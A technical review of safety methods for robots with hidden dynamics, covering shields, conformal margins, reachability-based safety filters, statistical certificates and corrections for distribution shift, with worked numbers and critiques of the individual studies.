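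Prediction errors can quickly add up to more than the budget. On HalfCheetah, multiplying the average state prediction error by the measured sensitivity of the cost networks gives about 0.04 cost units per step. Over 125 steps, this adds up to 5, the largest budget tested on that task. The cost prediction error would be zero under one condition, but a diagnostic version of that condition held for only about 70% to 90% of transitions, depending on the environment.

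The experiments used five simulated benchmarks with 100 test tasks each. In three, the robot could not observe goals or obstacles and had to remember where it had met them. The obstacles in these three were near the centre in training but near the edges in testing. The other two benchmarks varied a target speed. The hidden quantity was therefore the layout or the task rather than friction or payload. The baseline was SCARED, the same kind of adaptive policy without a shield.

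| Benchmark | Reward without shield | Reward with shield | Cost without shield | Cost with shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid with hidden obstacles | 0.62 | 0.90 | 1.66 | 0.87 |
| Four-legged Ant | 248 | 324 | 1.34 | 0.34 |
| HalfCheetah | 253 | 154 | 1.84 | 0.35 |

On HalfCheetah, the shield reduced cost by 81% but also reduced reward by 39%. Kwon, Moeini and colleagues suggest that the state prediction error, which was larger than on the other four benchmarks, made the shield too cautious.

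With hidden obstacles, the shield increased the cost in the first two episodes for Point and in the first episode for Car. Over the remaining episodes, it reduced cost by an average of 25% for Point and 20% for Car, but this does nothing to prevent a collision in the first episode. The shield also exceeded the permitted average cost mainly when that limit was close to zero, which is the setting an operator would choose to prevent collisions.

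### Conformal margins on a robot arm

Neither of the shields described so far has evidence from a real robot. *Robust Operational Space Control with Conformal Disturbance Bounds for Safe Redundant Manipulation* (Liu, Zhang and Lin, 2026) tests a related method on a Franka Research 3, a seven-joint arm, at 1,000 control steps a second. The method treats everything the arm's model leaves out, including an unknown payload, as a single disturbance, rather than estimating mass or friction separately. This disturbance is the difference between the hand's actual acceleration and the acceleration the model predicts.

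An observer, a small set of equations that the controller updates at each step, estimates the disturbance from position measurements. The estimate lags when the disturbance changes quickly, so its error depends on how fast the disturbance can change. Robust controllers usually require engineers to specify a maximum rate of change in advance. Liu and colleagues instead set the maximum to the 90% quantile of the rates calculated over a sliding window of recent data, which corresponds to η = 10%.

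The safety rule is a control barrier function, as in CBF-RL, but it uses acceleration because motors control a hand's acceleration rather than its speed. If h is the distance to a virtual wall, the arm must satisfy

acceleration of h + k₁ × (rate of change of h) + k₀h ≥ 0

With k₁ = k₀ = 4, in matching units, a hand that is 10 cm from the wall and approaching it at 0.2 m/s must accelerate away from the wall at 0.4 m/s² or more. If the disturbance estimate could be wrong by 0.3 m/s², the controller requires at least 0.7 m/s². Among the torques that meet this requirement, it applies the ones closest to the normal controller's.

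In the tracking test, the hand followed a figure of eight, and after 15 seconds the researchers attached a partly filled water bottle, whose contents sloshed as the arm moved. The root-mean-square tracking error was about 4 mm with the observer, 9 mm with a neural network that predicted the disturbance, and 14 mm without compensation. The safety test used a virtual wall. The hand crossed the wall when the controller ignored the disturbance or used the observer's estimate without a margin. It stayed behind the wall with the conformal margin and with two fixed margins that kept it further away. These results show that the method can run fast enough on real hardware, but Liu and colleagues don't report the number of trials, so its failure rate can't be estimated.

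They also claim that, if the rates of change in the window are exchangeable, the arm stays in the safe set forever with probability at least 1 − η. This doesn't follow from coverage at each step. With η = 10% and 1,000 steps a second, the rate of change could exceed its bound about 100 times a second. The observer's error bound requires the rate to stay within its bound at all times, because the error at each step depends on earlier changes in the disturbance as well as the latest one.

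Most of these misses are probably harmless. If the controller underestimates the disturbance by 1 m/s² for one millisecond, the hand's speed changes by only 1 mm/s, and the controller can correct this at the next step. A long series of misses would be more dangerous, and a sudden change of payload could cause one. If the window held 1,000 steps, about 100 large changes would have to enter it before the 90% quantile reflected them, which would take at least a tenth of a second. The safety test did not show whether the hand would stay behind the wall during that delay, because the disturbance in the test came mainly from errors in the arm's model rather than a new payload.

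## How can safety be assured beyond the next action?

As the previous section showed, a shield that checks only the next state may accept an action that makes a crash unavoidable. Suppose a car drives at 20 m/s towards a wall on a road with μ = 0.8, and its controller acts 20 times a second. The car covers 1 m per step and needs 25.5 m to stop. If it is 26 m from the wall and keeps its speed for one more step, it will be 25 m away, which is still a safe state. But unless the car can steer around the wall, it will then crash, at 2.8 m/s even if it brakes immediately.

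The last safe moment to brake also depends on friction. On a road with μ = 0.4, the car would have to start braking 51 m from the wall.

### Simulating a recovery before each action

A shield can check safety beyond the next action by using a backup policy, such as braking. Before each action, it simulates that action followed by the backup policy, and accepts the action only if the robot comes safely to rest. At 27 m from the wall, one more step at full speed leaves the car 26 m away, and braking then stops it 50 cm short of the wall, so the shield accepts the step. At 26 m, the shield rejects another full-speed step and the car brakes instead, which the previous simulation already showed to be safe.

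Bastani, Li and Xu (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Statistical Model Predictive Shielding*, extend this test to robots with random disturbances. Their backup policy first uses a recovery policy, trained by reinforcement learning, to steer the robot towards a resting state, such as a parked car or an upright pole. Near that state, a linear controller takes over and keeps the robot there. They calculate a region that the robot never leaves under this controller, using bounds on the disturbance and on the curvature of the dynamics.

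At each step, the shield draws K random sequences of disturbances. For each sequence, it simulates one step of the task policy followed by up to N steps of the backup policy. The action passes only if the robot reaches the resting region safely in all K simulations. Because no failures are permitted, K must satisfy (1 − ε)^K ≤ δ, which gives 59 simulations for ε = δ = 5%. A poor backup policy fails more simulations, so the shield rejects more actions and the robot earns less reward, but the guarantee still holds.

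The theorem covers a run of unlimited length only if the permitted error shrinks at each step so that the errors add up to at most ε and δ. With both totals at 5%, the first step needs 114 simulations, the hundredth about 4.2 million, and the thousandth about 570 million. Bastani and colleagues expect engineers to keep ε and δ constant in practice, which limits the risk only at each step. At 5% per step, the union bound gives no guarantee for a run of more than 20 steps, although the true risk may be much lower if the robot spends most of the run far from danger.

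Simulated tests of the shield used a cart that balances a pole and a bicycle-like vehicle that avoids two obstacles. Both tasks were also changed after training, for example by making the obstacles four times as wide. The shielded robot stayed safe in all 100 runs of each version, which implies a failure rate of at most about 3% at 95% confidence. Without the shield, the vehicle crashed in essentially every run, even on the original task.

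The shield reduced reward by varying amounts. In about half the runs on the original obstacle course, the vehicle switched to the linear controller and made no further progress, probably because an obstacle blocked its way. With the wider obstacles, it almost always stayed under that controller. A version without the recovery policy was also safe but never made progress, because the vehicle could leave its resting state only if the linear controller could bring it straight back.

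Choosing each action for the cart took 0.39 seconds with 59 simulations, about 20 times too slow for a robot that acts 50 times a second. An earlier method that estimated reachable sets from samples took 57 seconds for a similar guarantee. The simulations are independent, so running them in parallel could shorten the delay.

### When the simulator has the wrong friction

These simulations assume a known model with a new small random disturbance at each step. Hidden friction, however, stays the same throughout a slide. If the shield draws a new μ at every simulated step, low and high values partly cancel out, so almost every simulated car stops in time.

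Bastani and colleagues extend the method to unknown parameters by assuming a prior over them. The shield updates this distribution from the run so far and samples parameters from it. The resulting guarantee averages over the prior. If the car's model gives ice a 10% probability, 59 simulations with one road type each will include ice 99.8% of the time, so the car almost always brakes early. If the probability is 2%, there is a 30% chance that none of the simulations includes ice. The car may then keep its speed. A 5% risk limit allows this, but the car will crash whenever the road is icy. If the prior is wrong, the 5% limit may not hold.

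### A value function for the worst disturbance

Hamilton–Jacobi reachability replaces the repeated simulations with a function that engineers compute before deployment. It considers every possible control policy, so the result doesn't depend on one backup policy. Let l(x) be the distance from state x to the nearest failure, negative if the robot has already failed. The value function is

V(x) = max over controls, min over disturbances, of the smallest l reached within the horizon

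If V(x) is positive, some way of controlling the robot keeps it safe against every disturbance within the modelled bounds. If V(x) is zero or negative, the worst disturbance can force a failure. The states in this second group form the backward reachable tube. For the car, if braking is the only option,

V = distance to the wall − v²/(2μg)

which is +0.5 m at a distance of 26 m and −0.5 m at 25 m. Now suppose that an unknown downhill slope could reduce the car's deceleration by up to 1 m/s². The stopping distance in the worst case is then 29.2 m, and the value at 26 m falls to −3.2 m.

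For most robots, no such formula exists, so a computer works backwards from the end of the horizon. At the last step, V equals l. At each earlier step k,

V(x, k) = min(l(x), max over actions, min over disturbances, of V(next x, k + 1))

A safety filter can then let the task policy act freely while V is positive and restrict it to safe actions when V reaches zero. If the value function is exact and the disturbance stays within its bounds, a robot that starts with a positive value never fails. Unlike the value that Li and colleagues compute over beliefs, this one ignores probabilities, so an unlikely disturbance counts as much as a likely one.

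The standard calculation stores V on a grid. With 100 points per dimension, three state variables need a million points and eight need 10^16.

### Adding friction as a state variable

The value function above applies to only one value of μ. *Parameter-Conditioned Reachable Sets for Updating Safety Assurances Online* (Borquez, Nakamura and Bansal, 2022) avoids recomputing it for each value by treating the parameter as an extra state variable whose rate of change is zero. One value function V(x, β) then covers a range of parameters β, which may describe control limits, disturbance sizes or obstacle positions. During the run, the robot looks up V at the current β.

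An extra dimension makes a grid even larger, so a neural network approximates V instead. Training evaluates the network at random combinations of state, time and parameter, and penalises it wherever its output violates the equation for V. In an example with three state variables and one parameter, training took 75 minutes on one graphics card, about as long as for a fixed parameter. Each query takes one pass through the network.

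In that example, a simulated vehicle tries to avoid another that is pursuing it. An engine failure halves the first vehicle's maximum turning rate from 5 to 2.5 rad/s. With the updated value function, the vehicle narrowly escaped, but with the old one it collided. The escape also depended on the engine being repaired. When the engine failed, the vehicle was already in a state from which it could not guarantee its safety with the weaker engine, because the value function treats the parameter as fixed and so leaves no margin for a sudden change.

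The simulation always supplied the correct parameter, and Borquez and colleagues leave uncertain parameters to future work. A robot that knows only a range for μ could use the lowest value over that range, but the braking car would then be held again to the speed limit for the most slippery road. Borquez and colleagues also give no formal guarantee for the neural network, which may output a positive value where the true one is negative.

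### One filter for many quadruped controllers

A quadruped's dynamics depend on too many properties of its floor, payload and walking policy to list as separate parameters. *One Filter to Deploy Them All* (Lin, Peng and Bansal, 2024) models the robot as a simple vehicle with a position and a heading. It treats everything this model leaves out, including slipping, as a disturbance of limited size. The filter therefore needs an estimate of the disturbance's size rather than of friction.

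They generated 1,000 training environments with one to ten round obstacles and disturbance limits of up to 1 m/s in position. For each, they computed the exact value function on a grid of 600,000 points. A neural network then learned to predict this function from a lidar scan, the disturbance limit and the robot's state. Generating the data took about 35 minutes and training took 8 hours.

During a run, the filter compares the robot's position with the position the simple model predicts from the last 2 seconds of commands. If the robot ends up 40 cm from the predicted position, for example, the estimated disturbance is 0.2 m/s. The filter collects these estimates over another 2 seconds, discards the most extreme fifth, and sets the limit to the mean plus two standard deviations. It then treats the disturbance as always pushing the robot in the worst direction.

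Lin and colleagues checked the network, but only against simulated environments. Using conformal prediction, they found that the network overestimates the value function by more than 49 cm at no more than 1% of points. The filter therefore intervenes when the predicted value falls below 49 cm. The stated confidence in this bound is 1 − 10^(−12) because the calibration used 10 million points. But all of these points came from 100 validation environments, so the confidence covers new points from those environments but not new environments. The 1% also refers to errors in the value function, not collisions.

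In simulation, the quadruped's payload was changed by an unknown amount of up to 1 kg, and the robot had to cross a field of four obstacles on floors with unusual friction. Each entry below comes from 100 trials.

| Task controller | Collisions without filter | Collisions with filter | Speed without filter | Speed with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agile learned policy | 25% | 9% | 2.10 m/s | 1.22 m/s |
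| Planner that avoids obstacles | 28% | 0% | 1.36 m/s | 0.97 m/s |
| Planner that ignores obstacles | 80% | 8% | 1.70 m/s | 1.04 m/s |

The filter lowered the average speed of successful runs by 29% to 42%. Removing either safety margin raised collision rates, to between 22% and 79% without the disturbance estimate and to between 9% and 55% without the 49 cm margin. The agile policy's own safety system, Agile But Safe, learned from that policy's behaviour. With it, the robot collided in 20% of trials, more than twice as often as with the new filter.

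Lin and colleagues then ran five combinations of planner and walking policy ten times each on a real Unitree Go1 in a small obstacle maze. In the slippery version, an oil-soaked tarp lay just before the first obstacle.

| Floor | Collisions without filter | Collisions with filter | Timeouts with filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 31 of 50 | 1 of 50 | 2 of 50 |
| Slippery | 48 of 50 | 9 of 50 | 1 of 50 |

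The filter prevented most collisions, but its 18% failure rate on the slippery floor is still high, partly because the filter needs data from that floor before it can react. Each estimate covers 2 seconds, during which a robot moving at 2 m/s travels 4 m. Lin and colleagues acknowledge both this delay and the possibility that the real disturbance exceeds the estimated limit.

The worst-case assumption also made the robot stall in tight spaces. To get it through narrow corridors, the researchers removed the 49 cm margin and ignored lidar readings outside a 90-degree cone in front of the robot. The demonstrations closest to obstacles therefore ran without the statistical correction that the margin provided.

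### A full-size car at the limit of its grip

In *Context-Conditioned Hamilton–Jacobi Reachability for Adaptive Safety Filtering*, Sahin, Yazoglu and colleagues (2026) again treat friction as an explicit parameter. They model a car with eight state variables and train one network for friction coefficients from 0.4 to 2.0 and a range of disturbance sizes and tracks. The network receives the shape of the track boundaries up to 254 m ahead, so it can handle tracks that were not in its training data.

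At each control step, the filter checks 129 combinations of steering and drive commands. It applies the one closest to the driver's command among those that keep the predicted value from falling below zero or dropping too fast. If none does, a learned recovery policy takes over.

The simulations used a controller designed to drive too fast, which left the track in every unfiltered trial. When the filter was given the correct friction coefficient μ, the car stayed on the track in all 30 trials of every condition, including conditions that combined unfamiliar tracks with μ from 0.4 to 2.0. Zero failures in 30 trials is still consistent with a failure rate of up to 9.5% in any one condition. On the unfamiliar tracks at the normal μ, the car averaged 13.07 m/s, compared with 13.16 m/s when it used networks retrained on each track.

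The results were much worse when the filter used the wrong μ.

| True μ | μ given to the filter | Trials in which the car left the track |
|---|---|---|
| 0.92 | 0.92 | 0% |
| 0.92 | 0.72 | 40% |
| 0.92 | 1.12 | 43% |
| 0.72 | 0.52 | 17% |
| 0.72 | 0.92 | 73% |

Errors in μ of up to about 0.10 caused no failures, but errors of 0.30 caused failures in about 90% of trials at a true μ of 0.92. An online estimator with normally distributed errors and a standard deviation of 0.05 would be off by more than 0.10 about 5% of the time.

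Underestimating friction was dangerous too. A low guess for μ only makes the robot slower in the braking example, but in a bend, commands that suit a slippery road can take the car off a grippy one. Engineers therefore can't make this filter safe by assuming the lowest friction they can imagine. A more modest precaution, taking the lowest predicted value over a range of ±10% around μ, kept the car on the track and reduced its average speed on unfamiliar tracks from 13.07 to 12.66 m/s.

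The road tests used a full-size electric car on a dry, closed course. Sahin and colleagues determined the friction coefficient beforehand (μ = 0.92) and gave it to the filter, so the car did not have to estimate friction while driving. A professional driver then tried to leave the track. The filter changed the driver's commands 84.1% of the time, and the car stayed within the boundaries in every session, at accelerations of up to about 1 g. It also stayed within them when the filter received friction values between 0.80 and 1.00. The researchers did not road-test errors of 0.20, the size at which failures began in simulation.

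An autonomous controller then drove ten timed laps of an oval with each of three networks. The average lap took 18.43 seconds with the network trained on the test site's tracks, 18.08 seconds with one trained only on other circuits, and 17.85 seconds with that second network after fine-tuning on data from the oval. These averages differed by at most 3.1%, which shows that driving on an unfamiliar track had little effect on speed. The comparison doesn't show how much the filter slowed the car, because every lap used one.

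Sahin and colleagues call their learned value function an "uncertified certificate". Statistical corrections exist for learned value functions, but they usually apply to one set of dynamics, and extending them to a continuous range of tracks and friction values takes further work. The safety condition also concerns only the car's centre of gravity, so a car could meet it with two wheels outside the boundary.

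### Predicting whole trajectories with ReCORS

The filters above rely on a model that engineers wrote in advance. ReCORS, a method by Ma and colleagues, learns the model from data. It uses the model before deployment to certify the probability that a run of the policy stays safe for K steps, rather than to correct the policy's actions.

A neural network first learns to predict the next state from the current state and action. ReCORS then alternates between the policy and this network to predict the whole trajectory from an initial state. Prediction errors build up along the trajectory, so each later step needs its own margin. To find these margins, Ma and colleagues compare predictions with 1,000 actual trajectories, which come from a simulator in their experiments.

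They use two ways to cover whole trajectories. The simpler one is the union bound. For 50 steps and a total of 10%, each step may miss 0.2% of the time, and with 1,000 trajectories its margin is the second-largest error at that step. The other method gives each trajectory a single score:

score = max over steps of w_t × (prediction error at step t)

If q is the 90% conformal quantile of these scores, the margin at step t is q/w_t. The weights allow larger margins at steps where errors are larger. If errors are typically 1 cm at the first step and 10 cm at the tenth, equal weights would require a margin of at least 10 cm at both steps, but a weight ten times larger at the first step reduces its margin to 1 cm. ReCORS uses 100 of the trajectories to choose the weights and the other 900 to calculate q. The two methods often gave almost the same result because the errors of the trained systems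 changed little over time. The simpler method was better for one of the drone tasks.

The prediction and its margin define a forward reachable set for each step. An initial state passes if none of these sets touches an unsafe state. Ma and colleagues check N = 2,000 new initial states, and if a share s of them pass, their theorem gives

P(whole run safe) ≥ (s − √(ln(2/δ)/2N)) × 0.9 × (1 − δ)

The square-root term is a tail bound that allows for an unlucky sample of initial states. The factor of 0.9 is the coverage of the margins. Multiplying by the last factor combines the confidence and the probability of safety into a single probability.

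### How strong is the guarantee?

With N = 2,000 and δ = 5%, the tail bound is 3.0%. Even if every initial state passes, the formula guarantees a safety probability of only 82.9%.

The proof also assumes 90% coverage for every fixed initial state, but conformal prediction provides it only on average over initial states, so the misses could all occur in runs from the states that passed. A sound calculation subtracts the 10% miss rate instead of multiplying by 0.9. If all states pass, this gives 87.0% with a separate confidence of 95%, which is higher than the theorem's figure. If only half pass, it gives 37%, while the theorem gives 40%.

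Direct testing could give a much stronger result without a prediction model. If the 1,000 calibration trajectories contained no violations, counting failures would put the risk at no more than 0.3%, with 95% confidence. The reachable sets are more useful for training because they show how close each predicted trajectory comes to danger, even when no violation occurs.

ReCORS uses this information to train the policy. The training objective combines task reward, the size and coverage of the margins, and the safety of the predicted reachable sets. A second network estimates the margins during training because the conformal quantile doesn't provide a usable gradient. Training starts with a short horizon, which grows by one step whenever the policy appears safe over the current horizon and the margins cover enough of the data. The horizon also grows after a fixed number of rounds so that training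 doesn't get stuck. The final certificate comes from a separate calibration.

### Results in seven settings

Ma and colleagues compared ReCORS with five safe reinforcement learning methods. On the cart-pole task, they could certify a high probability of safety for ReCORS over at least 50 steps, or 2.5 seconds, while no other method had a useful guarantee beyond 20 steps. ReCORS also improved on the others' verified safety in lane following and in two Safety Gymnasium benchmarks (HalfCheetah and a car that drives to a goal). That car's state has 72 dimensions, far too many for a grid.

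The other three settings involved drones: one that moves in two dimensions, one that moves in three, and a two-dimensional version with a curved safety boundary around obstacles. In these settings, one or two of the other methods had guarantees about as long as those of ReCORS, but only because their drones had learned to hover in place, and they earned much less reward. In several of the seven settings, other methods earned more reward than ReCORS but were always much less safe. On HalfCheetah, for example, two methods earned more, and one of them was the least safe of all.

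Measured violations were rare even over runs much longer than the certified horizon. The certificates don't cover those longer runs, so the evidence for their safety is only experimental.

### Drawing a new configuration for each trajectory

The theorem applies to a single unknown system. In the cart-pole and drone tasks, for example, all masses are fixed. If friction or payload varied between runs, the guarantee would depend on how engineers collected the calibration data.

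If each calibration trajectory uses a new configuration φ, drawn from the same distribution as in deployment, the calibration and deployment trajectories are exchangeable, so the margins still cover 90% of runs. But the guarantee then holds only on average over φ, and the margins grow because the model can't distinguish between configurations.

For example, suppose a car brakes from 10 m/s on roads with μ uniformly distributed between 0.2 and 0.8. Its stopping distance ranges from 6.4 m to 25.5 m. The narrowest region that covers 90% of runs extends from 6.4 m to 19.6 m. A wall 20 m away lies outside this region, so the initial state passes. Yet on the slipperiest 9% of roads, the car hits the wall on every run. On most other roads, the region is much wider than necessary and would rule out safe routes.

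If the engineers collect all 1,000 trajectories on one dry road, the margins will be far too narrow on ice. A model that estimates φ during the run could have narrower margins, but they would need to calibrate it on whole runs in many configurations, including the early steps when the estimate is poor.

### How the methods compare

| Method | Horizon | Hidden parameter | Source of conservatism | Computation | Source of probability |
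|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical shielding (Bastani and colleagues) | Unlimited in theory, per step in practice | Assumed prior | Limits of the backup policy | 59 simulations per action at 5% | Simulated disturbances |
| Parameter-conditioned sets (Borquez and colleagues) | Fixed in advance | Known exactly | Worst-case disturbance | 75 minutes of training in one example, then a quick query | None |
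| Quadruped filter (Lin and colleagues) | 2 seconds, by which V has roughly settled | Disturbance size, estimated during the run | Worst-case disturbance and a 49 cm margin | About 9 hours of preparation, then a quick query | Points from 100 simulated environments |
| Car filter (Sahin and colleagues) | 12 seconds | Friction, measured beforehand | Worst-case disturbance | 129 candidate commands per step | None |
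| ReCORS (Ma and colleagues) | K steps, at least 2.5 seconds for cart-pole | Assumed fixed | Margins for prediction errors | Model and policy training, then checks from 2,000 initial states | Calibration runs and sampled initial states |

A worst-case value function can bound the probability of failure only with extra information, such as how often the disturbance stays within its limit. If the value function were exact and the disturbance stayed within its limit in 99% of runs, at most 1% of runs would fail. Neither the quadruped study nor the car study measures how often the limit holds across new environments.

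Engineers could instead treat the policy and its filter as one system and count its failures on newly drawn combinations of road and load. The resulting bound would hold even if the neural value function were inaccurate.

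## What happens when deployment breaks the assumptions?

A certificate based on counting failures is valid only if deployment environments come from the same distribution as the test environments. Suppose engineers certify a delivery robot at a risk level of 1%, using test floors of which 1% are wet and the rest dry. Deployment can then break the assumptions in four ways:

- Known configurations appear at different frequencies. For example, the robot moves to a site where 3% of floors are wet.
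- Deployment includes a configuration that the tests never sampled, such as an oily floor.
- The configuration changes during a run, as when the robot drives from a dry floor onto a wet patch.
- The safety specification omits a hazard. The engineers may have counted collisions but not parcels that fell on someone.

### Correcting for a different mix of environments

Let f_test(φ) and f_dep(φ) be the probabilities of configuration φ in testing and deployment. The total variation distance, τ, is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any set of configurations. Going from one distribution to the other moves a share τ of the probability to configurations that are more common in deployment. At worst, the robot never fails in the configurations that lose probability and always fails in those that gain it, so

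Σ f_dep(φ) p(φ) ≤ Σ f_test(φ) p(φ) + τ ≤ ε + τ

With τ = 5%, a certified risk of 1% becomes 6%.

Another correction uses the ratio of the probabilities. If no configuration is more than B times as likely in deployment as in testing, then

Σ f_dep(φ) p(φ) ≤ B Σ f_test(φ) p(φ) ≤ Bε

If the share of wet floors rises from 1% to 3%, the total variation distance τ is 2% and the largest probability ratio B is 3. Adding τ to a certified risk of 1% gives a bound of 3%, and so does multiplying by B. A policy that always fails on wet floors and never on dry ones would reach this bound. For a policy certified at 0.1%, adding τ gives 2.1%, while multiplying by B gives 0.3%.

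The ratio correction fails if deployment includes conditions absent from the test distribution. If 5% of deployment floors are oily and the rest follow the test distribution, B is infinite but τ is only 5%. The total variation correction still works because it allows for failure on every oily floor.

Both corrections also apply to share guarantees. For expected cost, the total variation term must be multiplied by the maximum cost, so τ = 5% can add 50 unsafe steps to a 1,000-step run. An every-environment guarantee needs no correction as long as φ stays within the stated set.

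Neither correction covers a hazard that the specification omits. If the omitted event has probability h per run, the union bound gives a total risk of at most ε + h, but the failure counts contain no information about h. Engineers who kept detailed recordings may be able to rescore the old runs under a better specification.

### Why τ and B are hard to estimate

Both quantities depend on a deployment distribution that engineers usually have not sampled yet. B is especially sensitive to rare configurations. If 0.1% of test floors and 5% of deployment floors are icy, B is 50. But a sample of 300 test floors has a 74% chance of containing no icy floor, in which case engineers could not calculate the ratio from it.

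A rare configuration has less effect on τ, but a sample can still miss it. If engineers find no oil on 299 deployment floors, they can conclude with 95% confidence only that at most 1% of floors are oily. Estimating τ is also harder for continuous parameters such as friction, because two samples of measurements will almost never share an exact value. Engineers must group the values or assume a smooth distribution, and the estimate of τ depends on that choice.

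If engineers can visit enough deployment sites to estimate τ, they could also run the policy there and count failures directly. Estimating τ is mainly useful when measuring a floor is much safer or cheaper than running the robot on it.

### Allowing for a shift in outcomes

Vincent and colleagues compare the costs of runs rather than the environments themselves. Their robust bounds assume that the probability of exceeding any given cost is at most θ higher in reality than in the simulator. If the environment distributions differ by τ, then θ = τ is always large enough, but a smaller value may be enough because some changes to the environment, such as a new wall colour, may not affect the robot's cost.

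The assumed shift changes each bound differently. The table shows each bound at 95% confidence, calculated from 299 simulated runs of 1,000 steps, all with zero cost.

| Quantity | Bound with no shift | Bound with θ = 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Failure probability | 1% | 6% |
| Expected unsafe steps per run | 71 | 121 |
| 99% quantile of cost | 0 | none |

To bound the 99% quantile of real cost, engineers must bound the (99% + θ) quantile in simulation. If θ is 0.5%, this takes 598 runs instead of 299. If θ is 1% or more, no number of runs is enough.

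Ignoring a shift makes a certificate less trustworthy than its stated confidence level suggests. Suppose a policy fails in slightly more than 1% of real runs but only 0.5% of simulated ones. It has a 22% chance of passing a test that requires 299 simulated runs without a failure, although the test is meant to pass policies that fail more than 1% of the time with at most 5% probability.

Vincent and colleagues tested the robust failure bound on Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, by changing the amount of noise in its starting state. They computed bounds with θ set to 0, 5, 10 and 15 percentage points, 1,000 times each. Whenever the actual shift was no larger than θ, the bound held at least as often as guaranteed. But the deployment environment in this test was the same simulator with a different noise setting, so they could measure the actual shift.

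For a real robot, the paper leaves the user to choose θ, the size of the shift from simulation, and acknowledges that this may be difficult. Real failure counts are a poor way to choose it. If a policy almost never fails in simulation, using them to show that θ is at most 5% means showing that the policy fails in at most 5% of real runs. At 95% confidence, this takes 59 real runs without a failure, and those runs would certify the 5% risk without any simulation. The robust bound therefore saves real tests only if engineers have a reason other than failure counts to believe that the shift is small.

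### Checking a policy against real data before release

*Safe Domain Randomization via Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection and Policy Adaptation* (Danesh, Wabartha and colleagues, 2025) introduces UARL, a method that uses a small amount of real data to decide whether a policy has trained on a wide enough range of simulators. UARL trains several critics, neural networks that predict the policy's future reward. The critics learn to predict this reward accurately in the current range of simulators. In a slightly wider range, an extra training term pushes their predictions away from the usual training target, so the critics tend to disagree about unfamiliar dynamics.

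The release procedure works as follows:

1. Run a safe default policy on the real robot and record the data.
2. Train the new policy and its critics in simulation.
3. Measure the variance of the critics' predictions on the real data.
4. If the variance is below a threshold, release the policy.
5. Otherwise, treat the wider range as familiar, add a still wider one, continue training, and return to step 3.

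Danesh and colleagues set the threshold using the variance in 100 simulated runs within the training range. In the text they say it is based on the 5th percentile, but that would flag about 95% of familiar runs. In a figure they describe a 95% limit instead, which is probably what they used. Such a limit keeps false alarms on familiar runs to about 5%, but it does not limit how often unfamiliar dynamics go unflagged because the critics agree.

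The researchers applied the method to ANYmal-D, a quadruped with 12 powered joints, after recording ten runs of the default policy. At first, the simulators varied the robot's mass by up to 1 kg in either direction. The new policy walked stably in simulation, but the critics' variance on the real data exceeded the threshold, so the gate blocked its release. After the researchers widened the range to 3 kg and trained further, the variance on every real recording fell below the updated threshold. They widened the friction range in the same way. The final mass range was narrower than the simulator's default of 5 kg in either direction.

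The released policy then walked on concrete, carpet and coated terrazzo in 60-second trials with a 3 kg payload. It completed every trial without failing, overheating or drawing excessive motor current. This is encouraging, but the payload was within the training range, and trials on three surfaces can't establish a low failure probability. The vetoed policy wasn't tested, so we don't know whether it would have failed.

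An experiment with the simulated Ant robot ran policies without the gate. As training covered a wider range of masses, the critics' variance on the target data fell and the policy's reward in the target environment rose. This supports using high variance as a warning sign, although additional training could have caused both changes.

Passing the gate is not a certificate in the sense used here, because it gives no risk level for violations. The critics predict reward, and they may agree on a wrong prediction if the simulators share an error. The real data also come from the default policy, and the new policy may move faster and reach states the default policy never visits.

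The paper's theory doesn't establish that the critics will detect every parameter outside the training range. Its argument is that any such parameter changes the true expected reward by at least a minimum amount. But its assumptions only limit how quickly rewards and dynamics can vary between states and actions, so they can't ensure a minimum change. If every step earned the same reward, for instance, the expected total would be the same at any friction. The gate is more useful as a screening step for choosing which policies go on to a statistical test.

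### Predicting failures during a run

A robot can also monitor for signs of failure during deployment. *Failure Prediction with Statistical Guarantees for Vision-Based Robot Control* (Farid, Snyder et al., 2022) trains a neural network to predict from recent camera images whether a fixed policy is about to fail. If the network predicts failure, the robot switches to an emergency response.

A run counts as an error if the policy fails without an earlier alarm or if an alarm sounds in a run that would have succeeded. Farid and colleagues treat each run as one data point and apply the PAC-Bayes bound to the error rate, using a distribution over predictors instead of policies.

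A failure predictor can have a low overall error rate and still be useless. If the policy fails in 1% of runs, a predictor that never raises an alarm is wrong only 1% of the time. Farid and colleagues therefore derive separate bounds on the share of failures that the predictor misses and the share of successful runs that it interrupts. The bound on missed failures depends mainly on how many failures the data contain, so the predictor is harder to certify when the policy is safer. With a 1% failure rate, 10,000 environments provide only about 100 failures.

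The method was tested with a drone that avoided obstacles using depth images. One setting had randomly placed obstacles, and the other also had obstacles hidden behind those the drone could see. Each setting used 10,000 simulated environments to train the prior and another 10,000 to optimise the bound.

| Result | Random obstacles | Hidden obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| Collision rate without the predictor, in simulation | 25.3% | 51.4% |
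| Proved bound on prediction errors | 12.8% | 15.4% |
| Measured errors in simulation | 10.1% | 12.5% |
| Errors on the real drone | 1 of 15 | 2 of 15 |

All three errors on the real drone were false alarms. The predictors caught all 11 runs that would have ended in a collision, but even if we combine the two settings, 11 runs are too few to rule out a miss rate as high as 24% at 95% confidence.

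The bound covers wrong predictions, so it bounds collisions only if the robot responds safely to an alarm. The drone responded by stopping and landing, which took about half a second, or ten camera images. By the paper's definition, an alarm one image before a crash is correct, but it comes too late to prevent the crash. The probability of a collision is at most the probability of a missed failure plus the probability that the emergency response fails after an alarm. Farid and colleagues bound only the first probability.

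The guarantee also assumes that new environments come from the training distribution. If the deployment distribution differs from it by τ = 5%, the bound rises from 12.8% to 17.8%. A failure predictor therefore needs the same correction for distribution shift as the policy it monitors.

### Switching to a safer policy when predictions go wrong

*Conformal Policy Learning for Sensorimotor Control Under Distribution Shifts* (Huang, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) drops the assumption of a fixed distribution. The robot forecasts a danger score and adds a conformal margin, much as the adaptive shield does. If the total reaches a threshold, the robot switches from a fast policy to a safe one. For example, with a threshold of 0.8 and a forecast of 0.5, it switches once the margin reaches 0.3.

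The margin q grows when the forecast error exceeds it and shrinks slightly otherwise:

q_(t+1) = q_t + ρ(m_t − η)

The symbols mean the same as in the adaptive shield's rule, but this rule adjusts the margin itself. If errors can't exceed E, the robot has at most ηW + E/ρ + 1 misses in any W steps. With η = 10%, E = 1 and ρ = 0.1, this allows up to 21 misses in 100 steps or 111 in 1,000. Like the adaptive shield's limit, this one holds even if the distribution shifts.

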